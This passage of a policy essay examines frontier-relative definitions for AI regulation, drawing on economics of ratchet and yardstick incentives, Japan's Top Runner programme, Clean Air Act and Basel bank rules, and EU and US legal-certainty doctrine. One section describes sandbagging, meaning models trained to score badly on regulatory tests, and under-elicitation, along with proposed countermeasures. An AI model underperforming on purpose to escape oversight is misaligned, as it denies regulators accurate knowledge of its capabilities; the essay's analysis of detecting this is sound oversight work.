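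Firefox is also an unusually favourable case, because one organisation with a strong security team writes the software and can send updates directly to users. A hospital depends on many suppliers and may be unable to switch off its machines to update them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, as saying that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. He thinks developers should not release dangerous capabilities as open source.

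The same article gives the opposing view. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Duties that delayed every capable open-weight model would also delay defenders' use of those models.

Adaptation is probably much slower in biology. AISI's results cover only cyber skills, so they don't show how long open-weight models take to match the leading models in biology. But some of the defences on Toner's list, such as a universal flu vaccine, would take far longer than seven months to develop.

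### Keeping dangerous models covered

A law can use a threshold that moves with the frontier and still limit when models lose coverage. It could add an absolute floor, a fixed level of danger at which a model stays covered however far the frontier moves. It could make coverage permanent. Or it could end a model's coverage only when the regulator understands its risks.

The table applies these repairs to Birch and Elm. Elm is an invented open-weight model that scores 143 when it is released in August. Cedar is still on the market, so the ordinary line is at 146.

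| Rule | Birch (142, released in November) | Elm (143, released in August) |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten points of the leader | no longer covered | never covered |
| The same, plus an absolute floor of 140 | covered | covered |
| The same, plus lasting status | covered | never covered |
| Every new model covered until the regulator understands its risks | covered until then | covered until then |

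The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 set an absolute floor by fixing the general performance required for coverage at a 2024 level. A law meant to limit danger would do better to base its floor on a dangerous skill than on general performance, but then someone has to decide what level of that skill should trigger regulation.

AISI's main simulated network shows why it is difficult to choose a capability floor. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average and then stalled. A floor that required completing the attack would probably exclude GLM-5.2, even though its successor could write working attacks on Firefox. Setting the floor at step 10 would include GLM-5.2, but the simulation has no active defenders, so reaching that step doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

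A fixed floor would also let the number of covered models grow again, as Kumar and Manning forecast for fixed thresholds, so the regulator would need more staff over time.

Officials could raise the floor as defences improve. Heim and Koessler list society's adaptation as one reason to raise a compute threshold, and say that a threshold below the frontier could be warranted if society doesn't adapt fast enough. The floor would then depend on evidence about defences instead of on when a competitor releases a model. But it would no longer move automatically, so changes to it would again face the delays of ordinary rulemaking.

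Lasting status needs no judgement about danger. It suits the leaders' old closed models, because their developers can still monitor or withdraw them. It doesn't cover Elm, whose developer would have no duties even though Elm scores higher than Birch. Because covered models accumulate, it also loses much of the steadiness in workload that makes a relative definition attractive. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for 2025 to 2028 add up to about 60 covered models by the end of 2028, unless developers withdraw some.

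If the duties also refer to the state of the art, developers would have to keep testing old models with new methods, and some would withdraw models that customers still rely on. A law could reduce this burden by dropping the testing duties after a few years while keeping the duties to monitor models, report incidents and protect the weights. The EU gives a limited form of lasting status to models that the Commission designates individually. Their providers can ask for reassessment after six months.

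*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests a definition that separates well-understood models from poorly understood ones, as American chemicals law separates substances on the official inventory from new ones. A model would leave the category once regulators were familiar enough with its capabilities and risks, whether or not better models had come out.

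Understanding a model doesn't make it harmless, though. The chemicals inventory includes dangerous substances, and a regulator might understand very well that a model can help someone attack a power grid. A model should therefore leave the regulated category only if the regulator also finds that the remaining risk is acceptable or that another law deals with it. Better techniques could make that finding outdated, as Mozilla's experience suggests, so the regulator would need the power to reopen it.

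The Institute for Law & AI recognises that such a definition would be hard to apply. The regulator would need either a measurable substitute for "unknown" or a set procedure for classifying models. If every new model started as unknown, the category would include many harmless ones, so the law would probably still need a capability or compute threshold for entry. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so the regulator would also have to decide when a modified copy counted as new.

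Even a class limited to models within twelve months of the frontier contained at least 34 models in July 2026, and the regulator would have to study each one before removing it from the class. If the regulator fell behind, developers of harmless models would keep their duties for longer than necessary. Under a purely relative definition, the same delay would let models leave the class before anyone had finished studying them.

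## How do firms behave when the leaders' performance sets the rule?

Developers know how a relative definition works, so they can plan around it. They might keep a model just below the threshold, time a release to their advantage, or release a new model so that the law no longer covers their older ones. Economists studied similar behaviour long before anyone regulated AI, first in planned economies and later among regulated monopolies such as electricity and water companies.

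### Targets based on a firm's own results, or on its rivals'

A factory that beats its target this year will probably get a higher one next year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models how the factory weighs a larger reward now against harder targets later. Economists call the resulting restraint the ratchet effect. In Weitzman's model a firm's own success raises its target, whereas a laggard in AI faces a base that another firm has raised.

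A simplified version of the model shows how strong the effect can be. Let b be the bonus for each unit above the target, λ the share of any excess that the planner adds to the next target, and r the yearly interest rate. Then:

Net gain from one extra unit = b × r ÷ (r + λ)

Suppose a factory earns a $60 bonus for each unit above its target, the planner adds half of any excess to the next year's target, and the interest rate is 10%. An extra unit earns $60 this year but raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. The higher targets reduce later bonuses by an amount worth $50 today, so the factory gains only $10. It will therefore turn down any improvement that costs more than $10 a unit, though it would have paid up to $60 if its targets never changed.

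Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed judging each firm against similar firms. In the simplest version, two water companies may each charge only what it costs the other to supply water. A company that cuts its costs keeps the whole saving, because its price depends on the other company's costs. In theory, each company then cuts costs as far as is worthwhile for society.

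*Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (Faure-Grimaud and Reiche, 2003) shows that such comparisons can also cancel the ratchet effect when a regulator regulates the same firms year after year. If two firms' costs tend to move together, a high cost report from one and a low report from the other are suspicious. The regulator can penalize that combination by more than a firm would gain from hiding its efficiency. The result depends on the firms reporting independently. The paper also cites earlier work showing that firms invest less in cutting costs if they expect the regulator to take all the gains afterwards.

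Shleifer himself recognised that firms could defeat the scheme by colluding. Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2003), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, tested this in a laboratory. Participants played pairs of local monopolists who repeatedly chose their costs and prices. High costs brought a private benefit, which stood for the effort a manager saves by not keeping costs down. One rule capped each firm's price at the other's cost, and an alternative capped both prices at the average of the two costs. These are the payoffs to each firm in theory:

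| Price cap | Both compete | Both collude | One breaks the agreement and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other firm's cost | 144 | 400 | 544 |
| Average of both costs | 353 | 400 | 441 |

If the firms compete, capping prices at the other firm's cost gives the best result for society. But it leaves each firm with only 144, so they have much more to gain by keeping costs high together. In the experiment, this rule led to significantly more perfect collusion and lower total welfare than the average-cost rule. A regulator that leaves competing firms very little may therefore do worse than a more generous one. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) found in a theoretical model that firms have more difficulty sustaining collusion if the regulator rewards the one that tells the truth.

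### When the comparison decides who is covered

In all these theories, the comparison with the leaders determines how hard a firm has to work. In a relative definition of a regulated AI model, it determines whether the developer has the duties. This reverses part of the incentive, because a factory has more to do when its target rises, while an AI developer just above the threshold is freed from the duties when the threshold rises past its model.

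Return to the invented case in which Cedar leads with 156 and the law covers every model within ten points, so the line is at 146. Suppose that the duties cost $30 million a year for each covered model and that every extra point on the index brings in $5 million a year in sales. One developer is finishing a model called Oak, which could score 148. Cedar's developer also sells two older models, which score 147 and 149, and is about to release a successor called Spruce, which could score 160. If the regulator updates the line at once, each developer's choice looks like this, in millions of dollars a year:

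| Choice | Extra sales | Cost of duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release Oak at 145 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release Oak at 148 | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Release Spruce at 156 | 0 | 120 | −120 |
| Release Spruce at 160 | 20 | 60 | −40 |

Oak's developer gains $15 million a year by weakening its model by three points. It would do so for any model that could score less than 151, because above that the lost sales exceed the cost of the duties. Cedar's developer has the opposite incentive. If Spruce scored 156, it would be the company's fourth covered model. If it scored 160, it would raise the line to 150, and the two older models would no longer be covered, even though they had not become any safer. The higher score would save the company $60 million in duties and bring in extra sales.

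Oak's developer would be just as tempted to hide below a fixed threshold. A fault specific to relative definitions is that releasing a better model frees older ones from regulation. Under a relative definition, Oak's developer can also delay Oak for a few months if it expects Spruce soon, and then release it at 148 without any duties.

Weitzman's effect hardly applies to the leader, which is covered whatever it scores and so has no reason to hold back to avoid coverage. Developers would not escape coverage by colluding to lower their scores either. If they all released models ten points weaker, the line would also fall by ten points and cover the same models. This is an advantage over a fixed threshold, which they could all escape together.

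Collusion is a bigger danger where the leaders' conduct sets the *duties*, as with the EU's requirement for state-of-the-art testing. If the leaders tacitly agreed not to adopt expensive new tests, the rule would not require any of them to run those tests. Potters and colleagues say collusion is a real possibility when firms are few and deal with each other repeatedly. Both conditions hold for the leading AI developers, who can also see some of what the others publish.

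### Japan's most efficient products

Since Japan revised its energy conservation law in 1998, its Top Runner programme has based legal targets on the best product on the market. The programme began with 11 kinds of product, including cars and air conditioners. It now covers 32, according to *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (Kim, 2025).

The government's brochure *Top Runner Program* (2015) describes how officials set a target. A working group measures the efficiency of every product in a category, with industry's help, and finds the best one. It then adds an allowance for technical progress and sets a deadline three to ten years ahead. Setting a target usually takes about a year and a half. For air conditioners below 4 kilowatts, IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC* gives the 2010 target as 3 to 4% better than the best products of 2005.

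A manufacturer complies if the average across its products in the category, weighted by units shipped, reaches the target, so it can keep selling an inefficient model that customers like if it also sells enough efficient ones. The working group also leaves some products out of the comparison, such as custom-made goods, products that a company probably sells below cost to improve its image, and products that rely on a rare technology with an uncertain future. This keeps one company's showpiece from setting an unreachable standard for everyone, though officials still consider the showpiece's technology when they estimate future progress.

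The table compares the improvements officials expected with the actual improvements. The figures for the earlier periods come from *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), published by Japan's Energy Conservation Center, and the rest come from Kim.

| Product | Period | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
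| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |

The percentages for different products are not directly comparable. Officials measured air conditioners by the cooling they produce per unit of electricity, so a 67.8% improvement means about 40% less electricity for the same cooling. For refrigerators, 55.2% is the fall in electricity consumption.

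bigEE, a website on energy efficiency, reports that 13 technologies improved by an average of 48%, against an expected 35%. This is hard to reconcile with a strong ratchet effect, because manufacturers knew that officials would base the next target on the best products then on sale, and most still did better than they had to. Refrigerators beat expectations by a wide margin twice in a row. Air conditioners fit Weitzman's theory better, since they barely beat the first forecast and missed the second, but they may have been approaching a technical limit.

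The results could also mean that the targets were easy. Manufacturers help to set them, according to *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, and they know better than any official what they will be able to sell in five years. The same page says that officials had never needed to take enforcement action, although the law allows them to name a company publicly and fine it. Shop labels also distinguish products that meet the standard from those that don't, so companies had a commercial reason to do well whatever the next target was. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) found something similar in a labour-market experiment. Workers held back a good deal when they expected employers to respond to high output with tougher demands, but this nearly stopped once there was competition in the market.

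Some of Japan's fuel-economy standards were looser for heavier cars and changed in steps, so a carmaker near a step could comply by adding a little weight instead of saving fuel. This further weakness in the programme is unrelated to the leaders.

### The cleanest plants in America

The US Clean Air Act also bases limits on the leaders' performance. Under Section 112, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits emissions of hazardous pollutants such as mercury from each type of industrial plant. For a type with at least 30 existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of the plants the agency has data on. A new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant.

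If the agency has data on 100 plants, the average of the 12 best performers sets the minimum. No single plant can move that average far, so an owner gains little by making its plant look dirtier. The law also excludes from the average some plants that reached the lowest achievable emissions only shortly before the agency acted, so recent clean-ups by a few owners do not immediately tighten the rule for everyone else. The agency must review its standards at least every eight years, but federal courts have held that it need not recalculate the minimum each time, so later improvements by the leaders do not automatically tighten it.

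The main dispute is over what "best-performing" means when a plant emits several pollutants. Suppose one plant emits 1 unit of mercury and 10 of hydrogen chloride, and another emits 5 of mercury and 2 of hydrogen chloride. The EPA has ranked plants separately for each pollutant, which in this case could produce limits of 1 for mercury and 2 for hydrogen chloride, and neither plant meets both. Industry groups objected that the law refers to the best-performing *sources*, meaning real plants, and that the agency had invented an ideal one. They also argued that equipment that reduces one pollutant can make another harder to control.

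The case for the agency's pollutant-by-pollutant method is that ranking whole plants would require the agency to decide how much mercury is as bad as a given amount of hydrogen chloride. Under whole-plant ranking, a plant with high mercury emissions could also help set a weak mercury limit because it controlled other pollutants very well. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the agency's method in a case about industrial boilers.

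A regulator of AI would face the same problem, because different models lead on different tests, but the consequences would be reversed. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, beat Claude Fable 5.1 on office workflows but lost to it on Humanity's Last Exam. Taking the best result on each test would create an imaginary leader better than either model. A duty based on that leader would be very strict, but a law that covered only models matching it on both tests would cover neither of the two strongest models on the market.

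### The most important banks

Rules for the world's largest banks come closer to a relative definition, because they compare banks to decide which ones are covered. The Basel Committee, in which national bank supervisors agree on common standards, wants banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide to hold extra capital. It scores each bank in five equally weighted categories, including size, complexity and links to other banks. For each measure, it divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks. The extra requirement starts at a score of 130, which means that the bank accounts for an average of 1.3% of those totals.

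A bank can therefore become globally important without growing. Suppose it scores 128 and all the other banks in the sample shrink by 3%. The total falls, so the bank's share rises and its new score is about 132. Exchange rates can have a similar effect. The Committee calculates the totals in euros, so American banks look larger when the dollar rises against the euro.

In 2015 the US Federal Reserve added a second method for calculating a bank's extra capital requirement. The Basel score still determines whether an American bank is covered. A covered bank then calculates another score by multiplying its own figures by fixed coefficients, which the Fed based on the sample totals for 2012 and 2013. This score replaces one of the Basel categories with a measure of how much the bank relies on short-term borrowing from financial markets. The bank must meet the higher of the two resulting requirements.

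With fixed coefficients, a bank can predict its score from its own plans, regardless of what its rivals do. All the banks can also lower their scores at the same time by becoming less risky, which is impossible if each score is a share of the total. The drawback, as with other fixed thresholds, is that banks' scores rise as prices and the economy grow, even if the banks are no more important than before. The large banks have complained about this for years. In July 2023 the Fed proposed changes that would have kept both methods. The capital requirement would have risen with the score in smaller steps, so that a bank had less to gain from staying just below the next step, and more of the figures would have been averages over the year.

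The averages were a response to how banks behaved. Some of the figures that count towards a bank's score are year-end snapshots, and banks have reduced the relevant activities in the final weeks of the year and expanded them again in January. The Basel Committee proposed averages in 2024 for the same reason. An AI law that compares models only on January 1 and July 1 would encourage developers to time their actions around those dates in the same way.

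### What carries over to AI

Only the bank rules use other firms' results to decide who is covered:

| Rule | Who is covered | What depends on other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Top Runner | manufacturers and importers of listed products, above a set volume | the efficiency target |
| Clean Air Act, section 112 | plants that could emit 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several | the minimum strictness of the limits |
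| Basel bank rules | banks that score at least 130 | coverage and the amount of extra capital |
| Federal Reserve's added method | banks already covered by the Basel score | nothing |
| Relative definition of an AI model | models close enough to the best | coverage |

Top Runner's good results are therefore weak evidence for a relative definition. They suggest that firms will keep improving even when their progress is used to set later targets. But manufacturers could not escape their targets by making worse refrigerators, so the results don't show whether Oak's developer would make a worse model to escape its duties. The bank rules are better evidence on that question, and they suggest that firms near a threshold will adjust whatever the regulator measures, at least when the adjustment is cheap and temporary.

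Top Runner and the Clean Air Act also keep a standard fixed for years after basing it on the leader's result, which gives firms a definite number to plan for. An AI regulator could do the same by updating its threshold at set intervals, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. The Federal Reserve's arrangement suggests another option, in which the regulator uses a comparison with the leaders to determine who is covered and a fixed measure of danger to determine how heavy their duties are. The Seoul commitments already have roughly this form.

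### Looking weaker than you are

A developer can stay below the line by getting a worse test result, without building a worse product. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In strategic underperformance, often called sandbagging, the developer trains the model to do badly on all the tests, or only on the one that lowers the overall score most. In under-elicitation, the developer tests the model in a way that does not bring out its abilities, for example by giving an agent poor software tools.

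Their own trial data show how easy this could be. With GPT-4o as the reference, Qwen2.5-72B is only 0.12 above the line, so about eight more wrong answers on the GPQA science questions would have put it below. That is hardly more than the chance variation in such a test, and nobody could prove intent from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have needed about 48 more wrong answers, which would be much harder to explain.

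Under the proposed screening rounds, a developer might avoid regulation by failing a single inexpensive test. With eight more wrong answers on GPQA, GPT-4o would have fallen below the 40% minimum and might have been exempted from the remaining tests, however well it did on them.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several countermeasures. They would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal violations. An authority could keep some test questions hidden. Exact instructions would leave little room for under-elicitation on question-and-answer tests, though the researchers admit that under-elicitation would be easier with agents. If the authority got a substantially better result with the methods the developer claims to have used, the authority's result would count.

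That last rule is probably the most useful, because it doesn't require anyone to prove bad faith. But it only works if the authority repeats the tests. It could choose which ones to repeat by following the logic of Faure-Grimaud and Reiche. The authority should run the tests itself when a model used as much compute as its rivals but scores far below them, or when it scores much worse in its filing than in its developer's advertising. Some of those cases will be honest mistakes, like DeepSeek-R1's failure to finish its answers in the trial.

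The rule does not deal with a leader whose score is too *high*. If Cedar's developer trained it on the test questions and it gained three undeserved points, the line would rise by three points and some rivals' models would no longer be regulated. Under a fixed threshold, an inflated score affects only the model that received it. A regulator with a relative definition therefore has to check the reference model at least as carefully as the models near the line, preferably with questions that developers have not seen.

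Release timing is harder to police than test results, because a developer can always give an innocent reason for a delay, such as further safety testing, which the regulator should not want to discourage. A developer can finish a model and announce it later, after a rival has raised the line or just after a comparison date. If the leader delays its release and only public models count, the line stays lower and its rivals keep their duties for longer. Applying the current line on the day of release, instead of waiting for the next comparison date, would remove the simplest tactic, which is to release just after a comparison date. The EU's compute-based notification goes further, because a provider cannot postpone it by delaying the launch, but this helps only with models above the compute threshold.

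Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to deter developers from deliberately scoring badly, because customers use the same benchmarks to choose a model. This incentive is strong at the top of the market. OpenAI even publicised the settings that tripled its model's score on ARC-AGI-3, which is the opposite of under-elicitation. A company that advertises its model as the best in the world would also find it hard to tell a regulator that it trails the leaders.

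Developers that compete in other ways have less reason to report a high score. A company that sells on price may lose few customers by scoring 145 instead of 148, and one that uses a model only internally, or sells a specialised model to a few approved clients, may never need to publish a general score. Reputation is also a weak check if the developer can submit one result to the regulator in confidence and show customers another. If developers had to publish the scores they submit, customers and rivals could compare the two and would have their own reasons to notice a discrepancy.

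## Can a developer know in advance whether its model is covered?

A developer plans a large model many months before release and has to decide early whether to hire evaluators, tighten security and leave time for outside tests. Under a fixed compute threshold, it can usually tell from its own plans whether the law will apply, but under a relative definition the answer also depends on what its rivals release. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a company unsure about the scope of a law may pay to meet duties it doesn't have, or miss duties it does have and be punished.

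Maple is another invented model. The law covers every model within ten points of the best one on sale, so the threshold moves as soon as the best score changes. When the company that makes Maple starts planning in January, Alder leads with 150.

| Date | Event | Line | Maple's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | the company forecasts a score of 144, with a range of 141 to 147 | 140 | would be covered |
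| June | a rival releases Cedar, which scores 156 | 146 | probably not covered |
| August | Maple finishes training and scores 147 | 146 | will be covered if released now |
| October | the company releases Maple | 146 | covered |
| November | a rival releases Spruce, which scores 160 | 150 | not covered |
| February | the rival withdraws Spruce because of a fault | 146 | covered again |
| October, a year after release | another rival releases a model that scores 165 | 155 | not covered |

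Maple's expected or actual status changes five times, and only the change in August results from the company's own work. The company could have tried to predict the line using the recent pace on Epoch AI's real index, 15 points a year. That would have put the line at about 151 by October, up from 140 and well above any score the company expected for Maple, so it might reasonably have planned for no duties. But the frontier moved more slowly than usual, Maple scored higher than forecast, and the company found out in August that it had two months to prepare.

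A rising line can only free models from regulation, so a rival's success never exposes Maple's developer to a fine. A developer can unexpectedly face new duties when a leading model is withdrawn, as in February, or when a rival's expected release is late. A change to the index can also bring a model under regulation, as the Artificial Analysis revisions of September 2026 could have done to GPT-6 Astra.

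### The words, today's line and the line at release

Maple's developer may be unsure what the law means, where the line is today, or where it will be on release day.

If the law refers only to "the best model" without explaining whether a withdrawn model counts, Spruce's withdrawal leaves Maple's status unclear even though everyone knows both scores. The unpublished American framework of August 2026 has a similar problem. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House briefed only a few companies, and that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

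Even a precise definition is little help to a developer that can't find out the leading model's score because that model is unreleased or the test is secret. The executive order behind the American framework, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), partly addresses this by calling for a procedure through which developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer that asks may learn whether its model is covered but not how close it is to the threshold, and other developers learn nothing from the answer.

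Nobody, including the regulator, can know where the threshold will be when a model is released. At the recent rate of turnover at the top of Epoch's index, a developer with a nine-month project should expect the lead to change about five times before the project ends. To solve this, the law would have to keep the threshold fixed for some period. Publishing better information would not be enough.

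Fixed compute thresholds also leave some uncertainty. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists several questions about what counts as training compute. These include whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether all the computing used to run a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. The paper also describes a hypothetical regulated model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Different states could answer these questions differently, but once a regulator has chosen an answer, a developer can apply it to its own records without knowing anything about a rival.

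### Legal certainty in the EU

EU law has a general principle of legal certainty, which is usually said to require that rules be clear, precise and predictable in their effect, so that people can determine their legal position (Martín Rodríguez, 2016, *A Missing Piece of European Emergency Law*). A company can rely on the principle to challenge a rule or resist its application.

The online fashion shop Zalando disputed whether it was subject to the extra duties that the EU's Digital Services Act puts on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission had designated Zalando for these duties in 2023, counting more than 83 million users. Zalando replied that only about 30 million should count, because the relevant part of its business was where outside sellers offer goods. It also complained that the law did not explain how to count users, so some platforms had reported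 all visitors and others only customers who logged in.

The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation of its eponymous* (2025). Zalando could not separate the users who had seen outside sellers' offers from those who had not, so the Commission could count them all. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the court held that legal certainty does not require a rule to remove all doubt about its interpretation. The legislature had expected the Commission to adopt a counting method, but the Commission's failure to do so did not make the threshold unlawfully uncertain. Each company had to choose a reliable method that did not underestimate its users. Zalando said it would appeal.

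On this reasoning, the AI Act's definition could probably survive a legal challenge even though the Commission has not prescribed any benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because Zalando needed information only about its own users, whereas a developer comparing its model with "the most advanced" needs information about other companies' models, which it may be unable to get.

In an older judgment, Case C-143/93, the European Court of Justice held that a Commission regulation on the customs classification of certain goods had become too uncertain to apply to new imports. The regulation referred to a list of tariff categories that the EU had since replaced with a significantly different one. The Commission had not updated the regulation to match, so traders importing goods after the change could no longer work out its precise scope.

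This case wouldn't help a developer challenge the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is outdated but clear. It would matter more for a law that based its threshold on a named edition of an index. If the index's operator stopped scoring new models on that edition, developers would be in much the same position as those traders.

A developer can't assume that the unsettled meaning of "most advanced" protects it from fines. When the Russian oil company Rosneft challenged EU sanctions, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state could impose criminal penalties for breaches even though the courts might clarify the sanctions' terms only gradually and afterwards.

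The AI Act itself gives developers some protection. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for intentional or negligent infringements. A developer that tested its model carefully and honestly concluded that it trailed the leaders could argue that its infringement was neither. That argument might prevent a fine, but the developer would still have to meet its duties under the Act.

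### Vagueness in the United States

American courts can strike down a law as too vague under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court said that a law must give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it prohibits, and give officials standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The case concerned a city's ban on noise that disturbed classes at a nearby school. The Court upheld the ban because nobody can expect mathematical certainty from words, and a school's normal activities made it clear enough what the ban prohibited.

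In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside decisions by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) because broadcasters had not had fair notice of a change in its indecency standard. The FCC had tightened its policy in 2004 so that it could act against a single swear word or a brief moment of nudity, and then applied the new policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had broadcast earlier. ABC and its affiliated stations faced fines of about $1.24 million. Fox faced none, but the Court still protected it, partly because the FCC's finding could harm its reputation and count against it in future.

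By that standard, a regulator could not fairly revise an index in December and then punish Maple's developer for failing to meet duties in October that did not apply under the old scores. A law can avoid this problem by judging past conduct by the scores published at the time.

The Court also explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact must be proved, not when that fact is hard to prove. "Within ten points of the highest score on this edition of this index" is clear in that sense, even though nobody knows next month's highest score. "State of the art" is much easier to attack as vague because it leaves open which tests matter and how close a model must be. Secret benchmarks raise *Grayned*'s concern about arbitrary enforcement, because outsiders can't check whether officials treat two similar models alike.

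Courts require more clarity from some kinds of laws than from others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses can study the law beforehand and sometimes ask the regulator what it means. It also allowed more vagueness in laws with civil rather than criminal penalties, and in laws that punish only knowing violations. Courts are stricter about laws that restrict speech, and a developer of open-weight models might argue that publishing weights is speech.

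This uncertainty makes a relative definition much safer as the trigger for a reporting duty than for a ban, because a one-point difference in score is a poor reason to delay a release or penalize a developer. If Maple's developer is unsure whether the model is covered, it can send in its test results anyway with little effort. If the law prohibits release without approval, a cautious developer has to delay a product that may not need approval, and a less cautious one risks a serious penalty.

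These tests largely do not apply to a voluntary scheme, because there may be no penalty for a court to set aside. The 2026 executive order also creates no rights that companies can enforce against the government. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the framework could become a de facto industry standard if federal contracts came to depend on participation. Companies would then have to comply without the procedural protections of ordinary regulation, and smaller ones might not know when the framework applied to them.

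Some critics think this has already happened. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims that the administration is regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street, who calls the framework a de facto licensing regime. The complaint is more credible coming from both, since ARI wants stronger public rules and Thierer fears a burdensome regime, but it doesn't prove that officials have blocked anyone. The effect on planning is easier to see. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow up to 30 days for government access.

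### Who decides what "most advanced" means?

Suppose Congress passed a law covering "the most advanced models" and an agency issued guidance interpreting that as models within ten points of the leader. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves which interpretation is best, though they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

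The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the difference with electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to regulate "small" electric motors, and the department counted motors of up to three horsepower as small. Manufacturers argued that anything from one to three horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today the court would compare the two definitions and choose the better reading of the law.

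For the same reason, Maple's developer could not treat the agency's ten-point margin as settled until a court had ruled. Congress can largely prevent this uncertainty by expressly authorising the agency to define and update the term. But if Congress authorises the agency only to adjust a compute figure, the agency might not be able to switch to capability tests later. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts also want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance.

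A broader authorisation could violate the rule that Congress may not delegate its power to legislate. Courts have long been lenient, requiring only that the statute give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has used the rule to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. In 2024, when the Institute for Law & AI was writing, it seemed possible that the Court would become stricter.

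The Court instead upheld a broad delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), by six votes to three. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for groups such as rural and low-income customers. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund at a rate the FCC sets every quarter. The law describes universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and requires the FCC to consider which services a substantial majority of residential customers have chosen to buy. The Court found that the law as a whole gave the FCC enough guidance. This is encouraging for a relative definition, because the standard Congress used changes with technology and depends partly on private choices.

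### Does the leading company make the law?

Under a relative definition, OpenAI could change Meta's legal duties by releasing a model. American courts are suspicious of laws that give companies power over their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners jointly set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that the law let private parties regulate companies whose interests could conflict with their own.

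A leading AI developer has such conflicts. If Cedar's developer releases Spruce, it frees both Maple and its own older models from regulation, and if it later withdraws Spruce, it brings a competitor back under regulation. It might well consider these effects when it chooses a date for either step.

The counterargument is that the leading developer doesn't make any rule. Congress chooses the formula, and the developer's release only changes the result, just as a bank's score under the Basel rules can rise because other banks have shrunk. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law that started compulsory federal inspection at a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved. The Court reasoned that Congress had written the rule and set a condition for its use. Those growers voted directly on regulation, while an AI developer releases a model mainly to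 sell it. The argument that Congress would be delegating its power to the leading developer therefore looks weak, unless the law lets that developer choose the margin or decide which models count.

The objection is stronger against whoever runs the index, because their choice of tests and weights can change which models are regulated without anyone releasing a model. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed a private non-profit company to help run the telephone fund and project how much money it will need, because the FCC keeps the final decision. The company's figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. An AI agency could review each new edition of an index in the same way, with a short delay and the power to reject a change.

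### "State of the art" in other laws

A defender of relative definitions can point out that many legal standards already change with technology. The EU's data protection law, for instance, requires security measures that take account of the state of the art. In its *Kalkar* decision of 1978, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a nuclear law that required precautions in line with "the state of science and technology". The court reasoned that a rigid statutory safety standard would hinder technical progress and the protection of people's rights.

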